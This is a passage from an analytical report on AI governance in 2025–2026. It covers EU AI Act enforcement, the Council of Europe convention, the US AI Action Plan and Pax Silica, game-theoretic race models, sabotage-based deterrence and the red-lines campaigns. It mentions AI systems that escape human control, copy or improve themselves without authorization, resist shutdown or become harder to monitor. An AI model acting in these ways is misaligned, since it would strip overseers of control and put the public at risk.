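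American pressure may have made a delay easier to propose, particularly while the EU was trying to protect its exports from tariffs. But late standards and demands from European industry would probably have caused a similar delay on their own, and they explain much better which rules the EU chose to postpone.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit responsible for evaluations, which must check some of the world's largest technology companies, had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

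The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. According to Mondaq, one set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security and outside evaluations. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Chinese companies also received requests, according to Arab 48, which weakens any claim that the EU was singling out American companies. A request does not mean that a company has been found to have broken the law, but if the replies are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself and eventually impose penalties.

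In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there were, how they affected Europe and what each company had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, also summarizes a report that the Commission wanted to know whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. The United States had dropped its own reporting duty for these companies in January 2025.

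The Act still depends heavily on what developers choose to disclose. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Until it does, the Act will be binding, but verification will be rather weak.

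### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe adopted its AI convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September. Parties must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must provide for transparency, accountability, risk assessment, and remedies for people whose rights an AI system violates. The convention contains no compute threshold and no specific test for dangerous capabilities, so a government could comply without adopting anything like the AI Act's rules for frontier models.

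Each party must apply the convention's principles to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For other private activity, a party can either apply the same principles directly or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. According to declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway promised to apply the principles to private actors, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU said it would apply the principles through the AI Act.

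Under the second option, a government must address the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, but it decides which laws or policies to use. During the negotiations, Euractiv reported that the United States, then under the Biden administration, wanted to leave private companies outside the treaty unless a country opted to include them. American reluctance to let a treaty govern its companies therefore did not begin with Trump.

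Article 3 also lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law, including human rights obligations, and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company training an unreleased frontier model might therefore have few obligations even in a country that had ratified the convention.

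The United States signed on the first day. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that a signatory must not defeat the object and purpose of a treaty while deciding whether to ratify it. The rule comes from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the United States has never ratified, although American governments have accepted many of its provisions as customary law. A signatory can end this limited duty by making clear that it does not intend to join.

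By October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member of the Council, so four more parties must ratify, including at least three Council members.

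Portfolio draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments get credit for signing, while ratification takes parliamentary time and may require new domestic rules. The convention would also create a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting with no power to punish anyone that could still develop shared expectations about compliance.

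The United States is unlikely to ratify a treaty soon. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, according to the report that Uuk summarizes, but their Senate majority is well short of the two-thirds needed for ratification.

### What compliance costs

American officials and many companies say that European rules cost too much. Most estimates of the AI Act's costs are forecasts. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Renda et al., 2021), prepared for the European Commission, lists the tasks that the draft law would create, estimates how long each would take and multiplies the hours by wages. For a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop, it estimates compliance at about €29,000, or 17% of the development cost. A company with no quality management system would also pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one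 up, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, used these figures to forecast that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. In one example, a company with a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10% spends up to €400,000, or 40% of its profit, to bring one high-risk system to market. Mueller wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, whose parent organization receives money from technology companies.

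Members of the original research team objected to this use of their work. The 17% figure applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be a small minority, and only to companies that were doing none of the required work already. A medical device manufacturer already has a quality management system. Their objection undermines the €31 billion total, but a start-up entering a high-risk field without such a system could still face costs near those in Mueller's example.

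Both calculations used the 2021 draft, which had no chapter on general-purpose models, so we cannot use them to estimate what OpenAI or Google now pays to comply with the rules that the American mission attacked.

Researchers have measured effects of an older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. Relative to the American trend, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%.

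This design removes influences that affected both places equally, such as a worldwide change in investors' mood. But if an investor moved money from a European start-up to an American one, European investment would fall and American investment would rise, so the gap between them would overstate the total loss. The study also covers only the first few months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how officials would apply the law.

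*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It finds that GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and that the entry of new apps fell by half. Using an economic model, it estimates that the missing apps would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by about a third. The estimate excludes the value of better privacy, which was the purpose of the law.

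These costs are substantial, and anyone designing a broad AI rule should take them seriously. The comparison with the GDPR works best for the high-risk provisions, which also apply to many ordinary businesses. It works much less well for the systemic-risk duties, since these cover a small number of developers with very large budgets. The evidence on cost therefore supports the delay the EU chose more than the one the Americans asked for.

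Companies also object to the economic cost of slower adoption. Google signed the code but warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the rules risk slowing AI in Europe, and said AI could add 8%, or €1.4 trillion, to the European economy each year by 2034. That figure estimates AI's possible contribution, so the Act would cost Europe that much only if it prevented the entire gain.

### Do the rules protect large companies?

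Vance suspected established companies of asking for safety rules that would hurt their smaller rivals. The economic reasoning is sound, because many compliance costs do not grow in proportion to a company's size. A rule that costs every company $1 million would take 10% of revenue from a firm with $10 million in revenue, but only 0.01% from a firm with $10 billion. The rule could push the small firm out of the market even if it treats all companies alike.

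In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, although it persisted in advertising.

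Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by applying a rule only to firms above a certain size, as the AI Act does indirectly with its threshold of 10^25 training operations. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, reaching the threshold takes about 7 million hours of chip time. At $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million for the final training run alone, before salaries and failed experiments. A firm with $10 million in revenue could not pay for this without outside investors, so the typical small business never faces the extra duties. A firm that does have such investors may be able to afford much more than its revenue suggests.

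A fixed threshold protects smaller developers less as chips improve. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a training run at the threshold will cost $3.5 million after four years, and smaller developers will begin to exceed it. The Commission can adjust the threshold, but it has to keep doing so as computing costs fall.

Thresholds also do little for a company that wants to compete at the frontier. Suppose a full safety programme costs $10 million a year. A challenger with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of its revenue on the programme, while an incumbent with $100 billion would spend 0.01%. Exempting the challenger would remove that disadvantage, but its model could be just as dangerous as the incumbent's. Public money for testing, or shared testing facilities, would reduce the cost and keep the safeguard.

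The rules for high-risk systems depend on what the system does and have no compute threshold, so a start-up that sells recruitment software has many of the same duties as a multinational. The EU softens this with simpler procedures and lower caps on fines for small firms, and the Omnibus extended some of this relief to somewhat larger companies. A lower cap limits the fine for a mistake, but the firm still has to pay for a quality management system.

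A threshold also can't prevent large companies from influencing the text. Kroet reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, said big technology firms had "structural advantages" in drafting the code. The Commission replied that all participants had an equal opportunity to take part. The groups accused these firms of trying to weaken the code, which is the opposite of what Vance feared. Meta's refusal to sign and the European chief executives' request for a delay also suggest that many incumbents would prefer fewer rules. However, a large company can dislike a rule and still gain from it if the rule hurts smaller competitors more.

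## The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the argument from competition with China

On 23 July 2025, thirteen days after the EU's experts delivered their code of practice, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered in January. The plan opens with the claim that America is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It has three "pillars": faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. In Paris, Vance had avoided naming China, but the third pillar includes the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies".

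The plan makes recommendations to federal agencies and places no new duties on companies. Its third pillar is still the administration's fullest written account of its objections to international AI governance and what it wanted instead.

### The complaint against international bodies

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, lists six organizations that had proposed AI frameworks or strategies. They include the UN, the G7 and G20 groups of large economies, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that sets technical standards. The plan states that the United States supports "like-minded nations working together" on AI, but that too many existing efforts have promoted burdensome regulations or vague "codes of conduct" with cultural agendas foreign to American values. It adds that Chinese companies have influenced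 other efforts in order to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

The Action Plan gives no example of a burdensome rule from any of the six international bodies it lists. One would be hard to find, because these bodies mostly produce soft law, such as the UN resolution that American diplomats drafted in 2024. The European AI Act is a much better example of a burdensome rule, but the EU is not on the list. A defender of the plan could answer that soft law tends to gain legal force, since regulators and courts look to declarations when they interpret vague duties. That is a reason to negotiate the wording of declarations carefully.

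The complaint about standards is more concrete. Buyers often write technical standards into their contracts, so a company whose design becomes the standard gains customers and its competitors have to adapt. If firms that sell cameras to the police of an authoritarian state write the standard for facial recognition, they may leave out limits on what the cameras record. The remedy is to take part in the meetings of the standards bodies, and the Action Plan recommends this rather than leaving any of them. It tells the Departments of State and Commerce to use America's position in these bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence.

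### Exports for allies and controls on rivals

The AI Action Plan called for the United States to export its "full AI technology stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". It warned that countries unable to buy American systems would turn to rivals and come to depend on them.

Under the proposed programme, the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to offer foreign governments complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, and selects the best offers. Federal agencies that finance trade and development then help to arrange the sales, provided the deals meet American security requirements. Trump signed an executive order on the same day telling the department to set up the programme within 90 days. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact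 Summit* (2026) describes further offers that American officials announced in India in February 2026.

The plan is strict toward countries outside the alliance. Under it, officials would explore using location-verification features on advanced chips to keep the chips out of "countries of concern", and would monitor buyers more closely where smuggling is likely. The plan also proposes new controls on the components of chip-making machines, since existing controls mainly cover complete systems.

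American export controls on China need allies' cooperation to work, because a Japanese or Dutch supplier could sell China what an American one may not. The plan therefore asks allies to adopt American controls and not to "backfill", meaning supply the goods that American firms withhold. If allies refuse, it recommends secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, even if no American company takes part in the sale.

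The administration was thus willing to support binding international rules with penalties for countries that ignore them. It wanted those rules to govern who may obtain the technology and wanted to agree on them within a chosen group, "avoiding the sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies". The Foreign Direct Product Rule also reaches further abroad than the AI Act. A European company may have to obey the Rule when it sells its own product to a third country, whereas an American company can avoid the Act by staying out of the European market.

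Exports and controls can conflict. The U.S. Department of Commerce has authorized G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a low figure for this generation, 35,000 of them would reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations in a little over eight days. Each sale makes a partner less likely to buy from China, but it also puts enough computing power to train a frontier model outside the reach of any purely domestic American rule.

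### Testing for severe risks

The Action Plan acknowledges that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and lists cyber attacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It calls for the government to test frontier models for these risks in partnership with developers. On biology, the plan goes beyond voluntary measures. It would require every institution with federal research funding to order synthetic DNA, which is made from a digital sequence, from suppliers that screen both the sequence and the customer. It calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation" and for work with allies to spread such screening internationally.

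The Action Plan does not discuss loss of human control in its third pillar. It comes closer in the first, which acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and calls for research into interpretability and control, mainly because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence.

The former AI Safety Institute was the government body responsible for most of this testing. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but he kept the institute's voluntary agreements with developers and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical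 weapons". According to the statement, CAISI would also look for backdoors in foreign systems and represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The same office would therefore produce evidence of danger and argue against foreign rules that might rest on such evidence.

In practice, the testing grew. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often remove a model's safeguards before handing it over so that testers can see what it can do. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated older agreements, so all five major American developers were taking part. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* judged that the centre's core work had changed little since the Biden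 years. It also noted that no law makes the centre permanent and that developers may withdraw.

Around the same time, the White House reportedly considered requiring review of AI models before release, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it. He did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to the blog post *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026). On 2 June he signed a revised version, which cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Participation was voluntary. The order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening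 Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

The order makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for setting a classified standard for dangerous cyber capabilities and deciding which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert could catch a mistake under this arrangement. The White House completed its testing framework in August but had not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A foreign government would have little information for judging whether to rely on the American tests.

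### Pax Silica and the Declaration on AI Opportunity

The alliance in the Action Plan became Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and data centres for AI. Seven countries signed its founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The EU joined in June, while it was preparing to enforce the AI Act against American developers, according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026).

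In the *Pax Silica Declaration* (Government of Lithuania copy), the members promise to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to cooperate in protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". The declaration barely addresses the dangers of AI itself, beyond stating that trustworthy systems are essential to security.

At the group's second summit, on 25 June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity, which 35 countries had signed by August. He said governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau was blunter, speaking of dispelling "the myth of AI global governance" developing at the UN and in a new organization led by China (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

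The signatories did not endorse Landau's claim. Their *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports "pro-innovation regulation", private investment and the joint export of AI systems. It mentions neither the UN nor China, and a government could sign it and still support a treaty on frontier AI. It is also soft law, in which the signatories "aim", "plan" and "seek" to act. The administration had objected to vague international codes, but the statement it used to build its own coalition is at least as vague.

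Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, lists similar criticisms of the wider initiative: that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He supports the project but finds few tangible results by the second summit, and warns that partners need to see clear benefits. Ten members later signed a further declaration in San Francisco, on 15 November 2026. According to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), it proposes five working groups, including one on regulation that favours innovation and another on security and resilience. According to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*, the declaration calls AI "Super Intelligence" because Trump had ordered the government to rename it.

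### China's plan and its cooperation organization

China published its own plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the American one. Premier Li Qiang opened a conference in Shanghai that day and proposed a world AI cooperation organization (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025).

The two governments agreed on more than their speeches suggest. Both plans promote open-source models, new data centres, AI in public services and policies that help innovation, and both call for safety testing. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) proposes regular risk assessment, controls that vary with the level of risk, shared information about threats, and platforms for countries to recognize one another's safety assessments.

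They disagreed most about who should take part and who may have the technology. China wanted the UN as "the main channel" and supported its new scientific panel and Global Dialogue. It offered developing countries help with infrastructure and training, and asked states to "reduce and remove technology barriers", which China has an obvious interest in because American export controls are such a barrier. In its plan, China also supported a role for the ITU and other standards bodies, where American officials feared Chinese influence. Lutnick also wanted CAISI to help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards.

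The Chinese plan does not limit the training of frontier models, prohibit any capability or provide for inspections. Its proposals include "bold experimentation" and faster adoption across the economy. Neither government proposed to slow down in July 2025, so the dispute was not between an American race and a Chinese offer of restraint.

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Brazil, Cuba and ten African states, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the organization's aim as the "sound and orderly development of AI", which is too general to show whether it will set rules. On 17 July the Chinese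 government issued a follow-up plan with measures in eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

### The race as a game

The argument from rivalry is that holding back is too risky for the United States because China will not hold back. A simple two-player game shows what this argument assumes. Each country chooses either restraint, which means accepting limits on developing the most dangerous systems, or racing. The table gives the American payoff for each combination, and China's payoffs are symmetrical.

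| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 4 | 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to China, so both countries race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to hold back don't solve it, because each country gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

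Now suppose that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the winner would end up with a system it could not control. If China holds back, the United States does better by holding back too, since 3 is more than 2. Shared restraint is now stable because neither country gains by abandoning it. But if China races, the United States still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so a race between the two is also stable. This version is an assurance game, and its outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

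Let p be the probability that the rival shows restraint. Restraint then yields 3p on average, while racing yields 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so restraint is better when p is above one half. More generally, if racing alone yields T, and T is less than 3, restraint is better when p is greater than 1/(4 − T). An agreement therefore requires more trust when a country could gain more by cheating. The country needs to be only 33% confident in its rival's restraint if T is 1, but 67% confident if T is 2.5.

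The prisoner's dilemma is a good argument against relying on promises or having one country hold back alone, but a poor one against binding rules. If a treaty's penalties reduced a cheater's payoff by more than 1, racing alone would yield less than the 3 each country gets from shared restraint, and both would gain if both joined. An opponent of such a treaty needs a further premise, such as that nobody could check compliance, which is the central difficulty for the draft treaties, or that the United States would win the race. If the United States expects 3.5 from a race that China also enters, it has no reason to accept 3 for shared restraint, however reliable the treaty. Landau's claim that "no state-directed rival can keep pace" suggests that at least some officials saw the contest this way.

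In the game, each country also chooses only once. Suppose instead both countries choose again every year, see what the other did, and answer any cheating by racing from then on. If each values next year's payoff at d times this year's, restraint yields 3/(1 − d) in total, while cheating yields 4 + d/(1 − d). Restraint is better whenever d is above one third, so fairly patient rivals could cooperate even with the original payoffs. This reasoning fails if a single year's lead is decisive, because the loser could no longer retaliate.

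### What the winner would gain

The plan's introduction says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits" (text in CNAS's *Noteworthy*, 2025). The military claim is the stronger one. If a model can find software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, the country that has it first can attack while its rival is still exposed, and no American president would lightly accept the risk of China having it first.

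The introduction also compares AI to the space race, which supports the plan less well than intended. In 1967, two years before the first Moon landing, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Outer Space Treaty, which prohibits nuclear weapons in orbit. They accepted a binding limit on the most dangerous use of a technology while competing intensely over its other uses.

The plan also suggests that America's lead may not last. It describes the risks in American frontier models as a likely "preview" of what adversaries will have "in the near future". If China catches up soon, racing alone is worth less, because the advantage is temporary. But it would also weaken the case for unilateral restraint, since a dangerous capability that American companies decline to build would probably appear in China soon after.

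People who want binding rules usually put the most weight on the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that a country racing alone has a 10% chance of causing a disaster worth −16 to each country. Its expected payoff falls from 4 to 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The country that held back would suffer the disaster too, so its expected payoff falls from 0 to −1.6.

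If both countries race, the outcome depends on whether the second racer adds to the danger. If the chance of disaster stays at 10%, each country gets −0.7, which is still better than the −1.6 it would get by holding back alone. If rivalry makes both careless and the chance rises to 20%, each gets −2.4. Restraint is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither country needs to trust the other. On these numbers, restraint becomes the better choice once the risk passes about 15%.

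Nobody has measured these probabilities, and at a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the original game hardly changes. The administration's own conduct is some evidence against very low estimates. It expanded testing for biological and cyber risks, and a single model led officials to consider mandatory review. But these are mainly risks of misuse, and the case for limiting development itself rests more on loss of control, for which the evidence is less direct.

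Much of AI policy also doesn't require a choice between racing and restraint. Screening DNA orders places almost no burden on AI developers, and protecting model weights from theft helps the country in the lead. The argument from competition with China doesn't count against such measures, and the Action Plan recommends several of them. The argument is strongest against long delays before release and limits on the size of training runs. The 30-day review falls between these cases, and Trump's worry about even a voluntary scheme shows how widely officials applied the argument.

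### Whether either side can trust the other

American officials had reasons to doubt Chinese promises. The plan's proposals on chip smuggling and on backdoors in foreign AI systems are based on the assumption that a rival will evade rules when it can. China had supported the Bletchley Declaration and the UN resolution, but these required little of it, so its support was weak evidence of good faith.

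Chinese officials had reasons for doubt as well. The United States had declared a policy of "global dominance" and was trying to deny China the chips it needed. Trump had also revoked Biden's reporting requirement, so a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether an American commitment would survive the next election. A Senate-approved treaty would be a stronger signal than an executive order, but it is much harder to obtain because it needs a two-thirds vote.

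Advocates of binding rules often reply that rivals do not need to trust each other if they can inspect each other. In the game, inspection raises the chance of catching a cheater early, which makes racing alone less attractive and makes it easier to believe the other side is complying. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to talk directly about AI. These talks may help each government judge the other's intentions, but they do not change the payoffs by themselves.

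### Deterrence in place of agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the threat of sabotage could restrain an AI race without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state close to building a system far more capable than humans would threaten every other major power, because it might gain overwhelming military superiority or lose control of the system. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. They could begin with spying and covert interference in a training run, move on to open cyber attacks on power supplies or data centres, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. A government that expected this would have little to gain by trying to build such a system. The three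 called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Suppose that, in the original game, sabotage succeeds with probability s, leaving a lone racer with nothing and giving the country that held back the same 3 as shared restraint. Racing alone is then worth 4 × (1 − s), which is less than the 3 from shared restraint once s is above one quarter. A country facing a racing rival gets 3s by holding back and 1 by joining the race, so holding back is better once s is above one third. If each country has a better than one-in-three chance of stopping the other, both should hold back, even without trust or a treaty.

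These figures leave out the damage from retaliation, which is the most serious problem with the idea. An attack on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an attack by one nuclear power on the territory of another. Governments would also have to judge when ordinary commercial progress had become a bid for dominance. Nuclear deterrence relies on events that are easy to recognize, such as a missile launch, whereas a dangerous training run may look much like the one before it. A government that misjudged the moment could start a war over a routine product or act too late for sabotage to work.

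Deterrence also works only while data centres remain vulnerable. The Action Plan calls for military and intelligence data centres that can withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". Better protection against theft and attack is sensible for other reasons, but it lowers s. A country that believes its own sites are safe has less reason to hold back. Developers may also learn to spread training across many sites or get more from each chip, which would give saboteurs fewer obvious targets.

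Because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang did not expect deterrence to solve everything, they also wanted governments to track advanced chips and protect model weights to keep both from terrorists, which is close to the Action Plan's policy on exports. They proposed that rivals tell each other in advance how they would escalate, and build large data centres away from cities. These steps require some cooperation, so the proposal reduces but does not remove the need for an agreement. It also does nothing about dangerous models that do not amount to a bid for dominance, such as one that helps an amateur make a pathogen, because no government would risk a war to stop their release.

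## The 2025 call for international red lines

Two months after the Action Plan, a large group of scientists, former leaders and Nobel laureates asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI, meaning uses or behaviours too dangerous to allow whatever their benefits. They published the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's 80th session.

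### What the signatories asked for

More than 200 individuals and 50 organizations had signed the call at its launch, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a commentary on the OECD's website. By July 2026 the campaign counted over 300 individuals and 90 organizations. Fifteen signatories had won a Nobel or Turing prize, including Bengio and fellow computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the body that inspects chemical weapons, also signed. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer signed as individuals. No major American developer signed as a company, though the Chinese developer Z.ai did.

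The signatories warned that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities and worsen dangers such as engineered pandemics and mass unemployment. They urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They wanted the agreement to build on existing frameworks and company pledges and to hold every developer of advanced AI to the same thresholds.

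The word "binding" appears in the campaign's answers to common questions but not in the call itself. The answers describe a treaty with a list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent body to oversee it. The organizers caution that these answers may not reflect every signatory's views. The signatories had asked for working rules by the end of 2026, but the organizers hoped only for a UN resolution inviting negotiations by then, or a statement by willing ministers to launch them.

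The organizers give ten examples of possible red lines without endorsing any of them, and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The first six examples restrict what people do with AI, and the last four restrict the systems themselves.

| Area | What the example would prohibit |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Giving AI authority over launches or critical command decisions |
| Autonomous weapons | Killing a person without meaningful human control and clear accountability |
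| Surveillance | Social scoring and mass surveillance |
| Impersonation | Deceiving users into believing that they are dealing with a human |
| Children | Generating sexual abuse material, or hidden or manipulative interactions with minors |
| Persuasion | Manipulating large populations with persuasive abilities beyond those of human experts |
| Cyber attacks | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure |
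| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that help people develop them |
| Self-replication | Building or deploying systems able to copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorization |
| Termination | Building systems that people cannot shut down at once after losing control of them |

The organizers deliberately left the word "extinction" out of the call. One of them explained in the discussion under *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates* that it would have kept most heads of state and organizations from signing. The call refers instead to losing meaningful human control, which the organizers regard as a precursor to most of the worst outcomes.

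### The statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and more drastic appeal, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which the institute defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They would lift the prohibition only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names supporters as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories.

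The Global Call would let a company build anything that crossed none of its red lines, while the October statement would prohibit a whole level of capability until scientists and the public agreed to allow it. The scientific condition reverses permissionless innovation, because developers would have to convince experts before building. The public condition goes further and would let voters refuse a system that scientists consider safe. The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition is met.

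Signatories disagreed about how strict the statement was. Russell, who signed both appeals, told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both descriptions fit the text, since the prohibition would be a ban until its conditions are met, and nobody knows how long that would take.

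With the statement, the institute released a poll of Americans in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". If he took that number from the 5%, he overstated the result, because a person can dislike unregulated development and still want the United States to develop superintelligence first. The 64% is the better figure, though it comes from a campaigning organization.

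### From cross-border harm to common limits

The case for binding rules starts with harms that cross borders. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* cites pandemics and financial crises as failures that a patchwork of national rules could not contain. When harms can spread this way, every country's safety depends partly on the least careful AI developer in the world.

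Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of releasing a model that leads to a pandemic. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. If nine developers cut their risk to 0.1% and the tenth changes nothing, the total falls to 1.9%, and the tenth accounts for more than half of it. In this example, an incomplete agreement would remove most of the danger, but its members could not get the total below 1% unless the tenth developer also reduced its risk.

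This reasoning applies to pathogens, cyber attacks and systems that escape control, but it is much weaker for some of the campaign's other examples. Social scoring mainly harms people living under the government that runs it, so the case for prohibiting it everywhere has to rest on human rights.

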